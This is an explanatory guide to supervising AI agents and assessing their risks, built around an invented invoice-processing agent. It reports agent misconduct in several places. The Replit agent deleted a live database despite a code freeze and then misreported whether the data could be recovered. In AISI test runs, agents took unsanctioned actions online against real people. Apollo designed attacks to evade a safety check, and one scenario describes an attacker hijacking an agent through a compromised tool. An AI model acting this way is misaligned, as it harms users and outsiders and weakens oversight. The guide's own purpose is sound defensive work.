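*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes some reasons why people check AI work poorly. One is anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Another is automation complacency, in which people check less carefully because the system is usually right. Flagging may help with complacency as well as capacity. In the earlier calculation, one in eight flagged invoices contains an error, compared with one in 100 chosen at random, so the supervisor has more reason to stay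 alert.

Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for what happens when agents produce more work than people can review. Reviewers begin to approve by reflex and may stop engaging with the work. Eventually they may lose the skills to judge it. This can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it.

Overseeing AI can also be exhausting. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 US workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity (*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, 2026). Axios reported that 14 per cent of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk (*AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026).

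According to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a high level of oversight, such as reading and interpreting its text, reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Respondents said their productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with four or more. The data are self-reported and come from a single survey, and busy jobs may lead people to use more AI tools, so the figures can't show that oversight caused the strain or that three is a safe number of agents.

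Supervisors can also tire if they are left with only difficult work. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) gives the invented example of an employee whose organisation automates all his easy tasks. Those tasks had been a rest from the difficult ones, and without them he becomes tired and less productive. The same could happen to an accounts supervisor who sees only disputed invoices all day. Checking some ordinary invoices as well would provide relief, and the random sample already requires it.

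### How experienced users supervise agents

People who know an agent well seem to replace some approvals with monitoring. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the periods between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

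Anthropic suggests that experienced users actively watch the agent and step in when something needs correction. This is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But these users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The figures only count interruptions, so they don't measure how many mistakes people failed to notice.

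Experience does not necessarily make it safe for an accounts supervisor to drop approvals. A programmer using Claude Code has usually set the task and understands what the result should look like, whereas the accounts supervisor sees invoices that came from outside and did not ask for any of them. Some invoices will also involve actions that the supervisor cannot interrupt in time.

### Weekly reviews at Asymbl

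Some companies review an AI worker's output much as they would a new employee's. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here’s How to Give One* describes one such company, Asymbl, which helps other companies combine human staff with AI workers and has about 170 people and 200 "digital workers". Salesforce sells the software that at least one of these agents runs on.

Teddy, one of Asymbl's agents, emails potential customers and tries to arrange meetings with a salesperson. Every week, human sales representatives review its emails line by line, checking the tone and whether it handed prospects over to a person at the right time. When an agent misses a goal, a manager studies the session, works out how the agent should have handled the task and edits the script that governs its behaviour.

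Experts review the work afterwards, so they cannot stop a bad email from reaching a customer, but they can prevent the next one. Because they read the full text, they will notice problems that don't show up in a count of successful meetings. Kathy Baxter of Salesforce argues that an agent that reaches the right result by the wrong process is a liability. For example, the invoice agent might pay a correct bill without opening the delivery record, and a reviewer who looked only at the payment would find nothing wrong.

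Another Asymbl agent, Bradley, oversees about 50 agents that prepare a weekly briefing for the chief executive. One week the briefing contained no new data analysis. In response, the company added checks at several stages, by both people and software, to verify the data before the report is finished. Baxter recommends placing such checks where errors are common, where the work calls for subjective judgement, and before irreversible actions.

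Salesforce reports large financial benefits, including $5 million of "productivity impact" in 2025, but these are the company's own figures, and the article does not compare them with results from agents that nobody reviewed. Asymbl's chief executive says that if he needed ten Teddys, he would increase the capacity of the existing one and keep the same manager, but reading ten times as many emails line by line would take ten times as long. Teddy already handles more than 1,000 leads a week, and reviewing each one for a minute would take nearly 17 hours.

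### AI systems as supervisors

Since people have so little time, companies may want AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Anthropic tried this in Project Vend, an experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In the first phase, in 2025, a Claude-based agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked there. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free items.

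In the next phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Claudius received newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs. Another AI agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, managed it, set targets, and approved or denied its requests to treat customers leniently.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away fell by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity continued in other forms. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic suggested that this may have been despite the manager. The models and tools had also changed, so the experiment cannot isolate the manager's effect. Anthropic gave more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before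 quoting them to a customer.

The manager's leniency might be expected, because both agents are built on the same kind of model. If a model tends to give way to a customer with a sympathetic story, a second agent that hears the story from the first may do the same. A manager built on the invoice agent's model would probably miss the same errors, just as a second copy of that agent would. This is a form of common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes many units fail together.

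The shop manager had to make commercial judgements and was open to persuasion, but an AI supervisor with a narrower job can work much better. Anthropic's automated check is limited to blocking actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also ran this check on the same dangerous commands, and it blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers caught only six commands that the check allowed, so combining the two would have raised the total to just under 90 per cent.

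The 89 per cent figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the check, and applies to commands the company describes as clearly dangerous. Apollo Research, an outside safety firm, designed attacks to defeat the check. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

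The invented company could use an AI checker to choose which invoices the supervisor should see, and perhaps to hold suspicious ones. The checker should use a different model from the invoice agent and have access to the original documents. Before relying on it, the owner should test it on mistakes the invoice agent has made. A checker that catches 95 per cent of errors invented for a test may catch far fewer of the errors its own model tends to make. For high-stakes actions, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that a person give approval, in addition to agreement among several agents.

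### What supervisors need to learn

A supervisor has to know the job well enough to do it without the agent. Someone who has never matched an invoice to a delivery record can't tell whether the agent did it correctly. That knowledge fades without practice, so the supervisor should process some invoices by hand each week. They should sometimes write down their own decision before looking at the agent's, which reduces anchoring and shows how often the two differ.

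The supervisor also needs to learn how this agent fails. Its written explanations may be fluent but wrong, and it may handle difficult invoices correctly yet fail on easy ones. Training should use real examples of its mistakes, including some that earlier reviewers missed. The supervisor needs to practise correcting an entry, withdrawing a copy's access, handing its work to a clerk, and halting all ten copies at once.

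The company can measure the supervisor's attention by adding invoices with known errors to the checking queue, provided that the software prevents anyone from paying them. Five a day would take 20 minutes and give 100 test cases in 20 working days. If the supervisor caught only 60, the company would have to use 60 per cent instead of 90 in its capacity calculation, which would reduce the daily catch from 13 or 14 errors to nine. It should also compare results from the morning and late afternoon, since a decline might call for shorter checking periods or a second person. The company should tell the supervisor that the tests exist and are meant to set a reasonable workload. Otherwise the supervisor may see them as a trap and concentrate on spotting the fakes.

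Training will not help much if the job makes good supervision impossible. UK Government Communications warns that reviewers need enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to challenge an AI system's output. Its toolkit describes an invented hiring manager whose employer makes training on an AI recruitment tool optional. She assumes her employer would not have provided an unreliable tool, finds its scores plausible and changes none of them. The company should therefore make training compulsory before anyone supervises the invoice agent, and tell supervisors plainly that an approved agent can still produce incorrect output. Rogelberg writes that in the survey by Bedard and colleagues, workers whose managers provided training and support reported less brain fry.

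### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this supervision a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that processes suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside that category. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

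Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

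Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

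Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee. An employer could give one well-trained recruiter the authority to overrule an AI system and then send her 2,000 applications a day. She would struggle to oversee that many effectively, but the Act leaves the employer to work out a manageable number.

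## Assessing the risks of work done by AI

How closely a company should supervise an AI worker depends on what could go wrong with the work. Employers can identify this using the kind of risk assessment that British law already requires for health and safety. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a wet floor or a fraudster's email. The risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

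### The steps of a risk assessment

HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk* has five steps: identify the hazards, assess the risks, control them, record the findings and review the controls.

To find hazards, employers should look at how people actually work, read past accident records, ask their staff, and consider non-routine operations such as maintenance. For the invoice agent, the records would include old duplicate payments and attempted frauds, and the clerks will know which suppliers send confusing bills. Non-routine operations might be the year-end close or a day when the delivery system is down.

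The search for risks should include the supervisor's own work. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of workplace agents, found that the most frequent and most severe risks in its data were concentrated where people interpret and act on an agent's output. For example, if a copy of the invoice agent writes "delivery confirmed", the supervisor may think every box arrived and release a payment, when the message meant only that a lorry came.

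The employer then assesses who could be harmed and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and what controls are already in place. When considering controls, HSE first asks whether the employer can remove the hazard altogether. If not, the employer weighs the level of risk against the money, time or trouble that further controls would take.

HSE warns employers not to rely purely on paperwork. They should review the controls after an accident or near miss, and when staff, processes or equipment change. A new model version counts as a change of equipment, even if the supplier installs it overnight.

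In *Smart but Safe*, an article on German safety law and industrial AI, Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer (2025) say that employers should ideally assess the risks before they select and buy equipment. The same timing makes sense for AI workers, because a company that has already paid for an agent will be reluctant to conclude that a script would be enough.

### Assessing the invoice agent

This assessment covers the invoice agent before the company adds any technical limits. The scores are invented and run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

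| Hazard | Who could suffer, and how | Likelihood | Severity | Reversibility | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong payee | The right supplier goes unpaid, and the company may lose the money | 2 | 4 | Easy before the payment run, uncertain afterwards | One payment, or every invoice from a supplier whose record is wrong |
| Duplicate payment | The company is short of cash until it notices | 4 | 2 | Usually possible, through a refund or credit | Up to 250 invoices an hour if shared instructions are at fault |
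| Agent obeys a fraudulent invoice | The company loses money to a criminal | 2 | 5 | Rarely possible after payment | A fraudster can try the same trick on many copies within minutes |
| Disclosure of confidential data | Suppliers lose control of their prices or bank details | 2 | 4 | Impossible | One email is enough |

Many companies rank risks by multiplying likelihood by severity, which would give duplicate payment and data disclosure the same score of 8. The owner should deal with disclosure first, because a supplier will normally refund a duplicate payment, but nobody can take back a price list that a competitor has read.

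The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by reversibility as well as by impact and likelihood. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also uses reversibility to rate the severity of agent failures, along with how widely the harm could spread, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. The faster an agent works, the more harm a failure can do before anyone detects it. If a fault in the shared instructions starts at nine o'clock and the supervisor finds it at one, it may already have affected 1,000 invoices.

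The likelihood score has to cover all the agent's work. If an error has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on each invoice, an agent processing 2,000 invoices a day will make it about once every 50 working days, or five times a year. At the same error rate, a clerk processing 120 invoices a day would make it about once in three years. The difference is due to volume rather than the use of AI, since seventeen clerks would together make the error as often as the agent does. A manager who bases the score on the workload of a single person will therefore set it too low.

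### The hierarchy of controls

After ranking the risks, the owner has to choose what kind of control to use. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks five kinds, with the generally most effective at the top. The invoice examples here adapt NIOSH's levels to office work.

| Level | In a factory | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
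| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Keep price lists out of the agent's reach, so it cannot disclose them |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones | Process exact matches with a fixed script |
| Engineering controls | Fit a barrier or ventilation | Have the accounts software refuse payments to unapproved accounts |
| Administrative controls | Train staff, rotate jobs, adjust the speed of the line | Write instructions, train the agent, have the supervisor check its work |
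| Personal protective equipment | Provide respirators | Insure against payment fraud |

The last comparison is loose, because insurance covers a loss after it has happened, while a respirator prevents an injury. When employers consider substitution, NIOSH advises them to compare the risks of the substitute with those of the original. A script used as a substitute, for example, would pay a forged invoice if the details matched a real order.

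Almost everything a company does to train and supervise an AI worker is an administrative control, the fourth level of the hierarchy of controls. Controls on the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", according to NIOSH, while administrative controls need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The invoice agent's administrative controls depend on the model following its instructions and the supervisor paying attention.

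An approval point combines two levels of control. Software that holds a payment until someone decides is an engineering control, but the person's decision is an administrative control. The testers in Anthropic's experiment worked with this arrangement, and most of them approved the dangerous command.

German accident insurers apply the ranking strictly to machinery. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer report that since 2021 the insurers' rules have required designers to ensure that continuously learning systems cannot make safety-critical decisions. One way to do this is to pass the system's output through a separate safety check before it can affect the machine. Under such a rule, a system could not qualify to make those decisions through training.

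Developers of agents seem to use a mixture of controls. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 developers and found that 15 restricted their agents to predetermined actions, responses or forms of output, 14 checked whether the agent had completed its task correctly, and 9 controlled which data and tools it could reach. Some of the others may have had access limits that did not come up in the study. Any that did not have such limits were relying heavily on the lower levels of control.

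### Do AI systems follow instructions better than people?

NIOSH's reason for ranking training low might not seem to apply to a machine. A clerk can get tired, forget the rule about carriage charges and skip a check, whereas the invoice agent receives the same instructions with every invoice.

This objection is partly right. If the agent followed a rule on 99.9 per cent of invoices and clerks followed it on 99 per cent, the clerks would break it ten times as often. The hierarchy ranks kinds of control by how well they generally work, so one administrative control can still be ten times better than another. The owner can measure both rates while the agent and the clerks work in parallel.

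But the agent is less consistent than a barrier or a fixed rule in software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that the same prompt can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model, differences in the rest of its input or changes in its environment.

An outsider can also interfere with an instruction. A fraudster's email cannot edit the invoice agent's instructions, but it can make the agent less likely to follow them. A fraudster can persuade a clerk too, which is a reason to put both kinds of training on the same level. NIOSH says that the most effective engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. Software that compares an account number with an approved list never processes the email, so the email's wording cannot influence it.

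Consistency can even be a disadvantage, because ten copies of an AI may all misread an ambiguous rule in the same way, with no disagreement to alert anyone. Good results on ordinary rules are therefore a reason to check compliance with those rules less often, but not to rely on an instruction alone to ensure that the AI uses the approved bank account.

### Few reliable failure rates

The likelihood scores need evidence, but little is available. Reid and colleagues say that researchers often have no consensus on how to characterise the failures of single agents or estimate how often they occur. Trial work will give the owner an error rate for common mistakes, but a rare, serious mistake may never appear.

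Assessors fill the gap with judgement. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing agents, assesses an example agent that does research for its users. It scores fabricated content 5 out of 5 for likelihood, because several studies have found that language models have a strong tendency to fabricate. Leaking personal data scores 3, because researchers had demonstrated attacks on language models but nobody had proved that they worked on agents of this kind. Both scores look equally precise in a table, although the 3 mostly reflects uncertainty. The invoice agent's score of 2 for obeying a fraudulent invoice is also a guess. The owner should write the reason beside each score and mark the guesses.

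The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the few counts of unsanctioned actions by AI agents. In July 2026 it ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

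The test conditions were so different that there is no reason to expect the invoice agent to act against outsiders at anything like that rate, which would mean about 160 of its 2,000 invoices a day. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was a simulated attack, and in some runs an error in the prompt implied that the agent could not solve it within the intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

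Even within the test, some models' rates were far from the average. AISI's figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included such actions, compared with 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. By the rule of three, finding no such actions in 44 runs is still compatible with a rate of nearly 7 per cent. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents had reused material that an earlier one left online.

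The incident is more useful for identifying hazards than for estimating their likelihood. It shows that an agent can act against outsiders to complete a task although nobody told it to, so this hazard belongs in the assessment of any AI worker with open internet access. It also shows the danger of a late review, since AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an administrative control, people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier.

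The owner can still reduce the severity of a risk when nobody can estimate its likelihood. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies that do not need probabilities, such as making a system stronger than necessary, designing it to fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread. The invented company could let each of the ten copies pay only a tenth of the suppliers. A copy with a corrupted memory could then harm at most a tenth of them, however likely the corruption was.

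### When copies fail together

Compartments of this kind do not help with a common-cause failure, such as a mistake in the instructions that all the copies share. The usual risk score often uses an average, so it may not distinguish a common-cause failure from separate failures in individual copies.

Suppose 100 clerks each have a 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule, and their mistakes are independent. The expected number of clerks who get it wrong is:

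100 × 0.01 = 1

Now suppose 100 copies of an agent share a single 1 per cent chance, because they run on the same model with the same instructions. Either all of them misunderstand the rule or none do, so the expected number is:

(0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 0) = 1

| | 100 independent clerks | 100 copies with one shared chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number in error | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99% |
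| Chance of five or more in error | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of all 100 in error | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The copies are much more likely to finish without any error, but the cost of errors often grows faster than their number. A company can correct one clerk's tax entries in an afternoon, whereas a month in which every entry is wrong might leave it short of cash or in trouble with the tax authority. If the cost grew only in proportion to the number of errors, a company that could absorb it might have no reason to prefer the clerks.

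Real copies fall between these extremes, since randomness and differences between invoices make some of their errors independent. Even a partly shared risk makes it much more likely that all the copies fail together. If half of each copy's 1 per cent chance of error is shared, the expected number of copies in error is still about 1, but the chance that all 100 fail is about 0.5 per cent.

The invoice agent's assessment should therefore have two entries for duplicate payments, because a single score would not describe either kind accurately. An isolated duplicate payment is likely but costs little. A fault in the instructions given to all ten copies of the agent is less likely but could affect any of the day's 2,000 invoices.

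Shared faults also make trial results less informative than they look. If 100 copies work for a week without misapplying a rule, the company has one week's evidence about a fault they would all share, no matter how many invoices they handled.

### Two ways to analyse a duplicate payment

Working out how a hazard such as a duplicate payment might happen is harder than naming it, and safety engineers have several methods for doing so. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forward from individual components. For each component, the analyst lists the ways it could fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and measures to prevent or limit it.

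System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses the organisation wants to prevent and examines how people and machines control the work. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed.

The invented company could have such an accident. A supplier bills it for 100 boxes but delivers only 80. A copy of the invoice agent holds the invoice for the supervisor and writes to the supplier, which sends the other 20 boxes and a replacement invoice under a new number. A second copy compares the replacement with the order and the delivery record, finds that all 100 boxes have arrived, and releases it for payment. The next morning the supervisor sees that the missing boxes have arrived and releases the original invoice too, so the company pays twice for the same 100 boxes.

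#### FMEA

An analyst using FMEA would go through the parts of the system one at a time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by linking each failure to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls. It includes failures of tools, such as timeouts, and failures of organisation, such as unclear rules for escalation. Three entries might be:

| Part | Possible failure | Effect | Signal | Control |
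|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery lookup | Returns an out-of-date record | Agent queries a complete delivery | More queries to suppliers than usual | Reject old records |
| Invoice matching | Treats a replacement as a new invoice | Duplicate payment | Supplier's monthly statement | Compare all invoices for the same order |
| Supervisor's review | Supervisor releases an invoice without opening the order | Payment for undelivered goods | Random second checks | Require the order number before release |

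The control in the second row would have prevented the duplicate payment, but the analyst would have to think of that failure, and the matching step worked as its designers had specified. The control in the third row doesn't help because the supervisor opened the records and they were correct.

#### STPA

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps for STPA. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and looks for scenarios that would lead to them. Here the loss is paying more than the company owes, and the hazard is that two invoices for the same goods are open at once. The control structure would show that both the supervisor and any copy of the agent can release an invoice.

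The analyst then considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Nobody releases a valid invoice, and the supplier stops delivering |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The supervisor releases the original after a copy has released the replacement |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A copy releases the replacement before anyone cancels the original |
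| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The hold on the original ends when the boxes arrive, although the query is still open |

Three of the four entries relate to the duplicate payment. The last step is to ask why those events were possible. The second copy of the AI had access to orders and deliveries but not to the supervisor's queue, and the supervisor's screen showed deliveries but no other invoices for the same order. The company therefore needs a limit on the total it pays against an order, whoever releases the invoices.

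#### Which to use

The six cyber agencies call traditional component-level analysis insufficient for agents, because security risks often emerge from interactions between the parts. They recommend STPA, along with a related method for investigating incidents called Causal Analysis using System Theory. The invoice case supports them, since an analyst using STPA is prompted to look for two people or programs that could release the same payment, while one using FMEA has to think of that possibility unprompted.

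Experimental evidence is modest. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared the methods on safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA were 12 per cent more effective on average than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. They found neither method significantly easier to understand or use. The experiment predates language-model agents, so the 12 per cent figure may not apply to them.

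*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to tools that use a language model for safety analysis. The controllers it examined included the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. It found hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed before errors are resolved. An accounts department could have similar problems. The study shows that STPA can find plausible hazards in such systems, but not that it prevents more accidents than a cheaper method.

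*RL-STPA* (2026) calls STPA a worst-case method, which is useful when failure rates are unknown but does not show which unsafe actions to deal with first. FMEA can help with this. Infosecurity Magazine reports that general risk guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, emphasises both component-driven and system-driven views. The invoice agent's owner could use STPA for the few actions that move money or disclose data, and FMEA for ordinary faults in the agent's tools.

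### Should agents do only low-risk work?

In 2024 the CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, noted that there was very little detailed guidance on evaluating the workplace risks of AI systems. The six agencies' guidance fills part of that gap by covering security risks from excessive permissions, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and the difficulty of tracing who or what caused an action.

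One of its scenarios involves an organisation much like the invented company. The organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the procurement agent and can use that agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions appear under a trusted identity. An assessor who looked only at the minor tool would have rated it low-risk.

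The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and warn against ever giving them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards and tests mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Organisations already use agents for riskier work than this. According to the same guidance, agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. Others write code or answer customers. Advice to avoid all risky work will therefore not help many organisations manage the agents they already have. Widespread use does not show that these jobs are safe, especially when so few organisations publish their failures.

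The guidance offers some of that help by recommending human approval for high-stakes actions. If agents did only low-risk tasks, people would have few such actions to approve. The advice makes more sense if the company applies it to each action the agent can take by itself, rather than to the whole job.

The invoice agent could then match and enter ordinary invoices, because someone can correct an entry before the payment run. It should not have permission to change bank account details, because the organisation can only guess how likely fraud is and may be unable to recover the money.

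## Controls on what an AI worker can do

If the invoice agent must not change bank details, the company has to set up its accounts software to block the agent from changing them. The block will work whether the agent has misread its instructions or been swayed by a fraudulent email. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns organisations in its interim advice not to rely on prompting alone. One reason is that the software around a model may compress its input during a long task and lose an important instruction.

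Software limits like the one on bank details are engineering controls, but they still depend on somebody configuring them correctly.

### The invoice agent's permissions

Least privilege means giving a worker only the access its task needs, for as long as the task needs it. For the invoice agent, the permissions might look like this:

| Action | Agent's permission | Who does it instead |
|---|---|---|
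| Read invoices, orders, delivery records and the list of suppliers in dispute | Yes, but it cannot edit them | |
| Prepare a payment | Yes, to an approved account and within set limits | A clerk, for anything else |
| Email a supplier | Yes, at the address on file | A clerk, for any other address |
| Add a supplier or change bank details | No | A clerk, after phoning the supplier on a known number |
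| Release money | No | A finance manager |
| Change or delete logs | No | Nobody in the accounts department |

The agent only prepares payments and adds them to the queue for the next payment run. The finance manager sends the run to the bank.

Organisations often give an AI worker more access than it needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The invented company would make a similar mistake if it let the agent read the finance department's whole mailbox because invoices arrive there. A separate address for invoices would solve the problem.

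The Centre also warns about systems that check permissions only when an agent starts. If a copy starts at nine and the owner withdraws its access at noon, it might carry on with the permissions it had at nine. The accounts software should therefore check the agent's permissions at every request. It should also prevent the agent from widening its own permissions.

### Identity and expiring credentials

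A program proves its identity to the accounts system with a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that works much like a password). Reid and colleagues advise against running agents on an employee's credentials. Following this advice also limits what the agents can reach, because all ten copies could do everything the supervisor can if they ran under the supervisor's login.

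Borrowed authority also creates the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for them. For example, a supplier who cannot edit the company's payment records might get them changed by emailing an agent that can.

A separate identity for each copy also lets the supervisor cut off one copy and leave the other nine working. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a register of agents, refusing access to any that are not on it, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. That comparison could reveal a copy that someone started for a trial and forgot.

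Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC counts every credential an agent can reach as part of the agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage. This includes credentials nobody meant to give it, such as a token in an old file on the same computer. The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. Turner also describes a setup in which the agent never has the credentials, because separate software adds them to each request after the agent sends it.

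If the invoice agent's credentials expired after 15 minutes, a thief who found one the next day could not use it. But expiry does little to protect against a fault that happens while the credential is valid, because the agent's ten copies handle about 62 invoices in 15 minutes.

### Separate duties and protected logs

The company already separates preparing a payment from releasing it. It could also split the agent's job between two agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests separate roles for agents, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". One agent would read the supplier's email and extract the invoice number, amount and order number. The other would prepare the payment from those three fields without seeing the email.

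A request in small print to pay a new account would then never reach the agent that prepares payments. A fraudster could still make the first agent extract a wrong amount, so the accounts software would have to compare the extracted fields with the purchase order.

The accounts software, not the agent, should log what each copy does. Each entry should record the copy, its model version, the invoice, the action and whether the software allowed it. Refused requests are worth reading because repeated attempts to open the bank-details screen are a warning sign even if they all fail.

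The agent should not be able to alter these records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating agents in areas where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. The NCSC goes further and says nobody should be able to change logs, where practicable. Once the company discovers a bad payment, logs help it find the other payments that the same fault affected, but they don't prevent such payments.

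### How a daily limit caps the loss

Suppose the company's average invoice is £400, so an ordinary day's payments total £800,000. The owner sets a daily limit of £1 million to leave room for busy days.

Now suppose every other safeguard fails. Every payment the agent prepares goes to a criminal, the finance manager releases each run without looking, and the bank recovers nothing. Two daily payment runs go out before anyone notices. The most the company can lose is:

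£1,000,000 × 2 = £2,000,000

Without the overall limit, the company could lose everything in its bank account, perhaps through a single invoice. Losing £2 million might still ruin it, but the overall limit cannot be much lower than an ordinary day's payments. The owner can add a second limit of £20,000 a day on payments to any one account. A criminal with one account could then take at most £40,000 in two runs, and would need 50 accounts to reach the overall limit.

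The payment software or the bank has to apply these limits to the combined total for all copies. If each copy had its own daily limit of £1 million, the ten copies together could prepare £10 million of payments a day.

Daily limits do little to prevent small, steady losses. An agent that wrongly pays two average invoices a day would stay well below the limit but lose £800 a day, or £200,000 over 250 working days if nobody recovers the money. A malfunctioning agent could also use up the day's allowance by mid-morning, leaving genuine suppliers unpaid until the next day.

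A limit on speed works in a similar way. The copies normally handle 250 invoices an hour, so the software might pause them at 300 and alert the supervisor. The agent's running costs also need a limit. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, used a coding agent for about a week in July 2025. CPO Magazine reported that he ran up $607 in charges on top of his subscription, including $200 in one day.

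### The Replit case

Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. But after nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

The code freeze existed only as an instruction. SaaStr says it gave the instruction repeatedly, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit's design made a freeze impossible to enforce. The agent could also write to the live data because the app used the same database for testing and real use, which SaaStr had not realised. In a blog post extracted on PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that its apps had worked this way until then.

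The agent then said that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin wrote in a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, that Replit's rollback function had worked. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about rollback, so the model may have produced a plausible answer. The Stack pointed out that the function already existed and that Replit had documented it. Anyone planning for a failure like this should learn the recovery procedure beforehand and not depend on the agent to explain it.

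Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and he promised better rollback and a planning-only mode (Fortune, 2025). According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the separation was still in beta when Replit published its blog post and was due to reach all users within weeks. Masad also promised a post-mortem, but Replit does not appear to have published one.

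By 1 August, Replit (2025) had given the agent access to its documentation and made it easier for users to tell the two databases apart. It added the planning mode in its *September 5, 2025* (2025) release.

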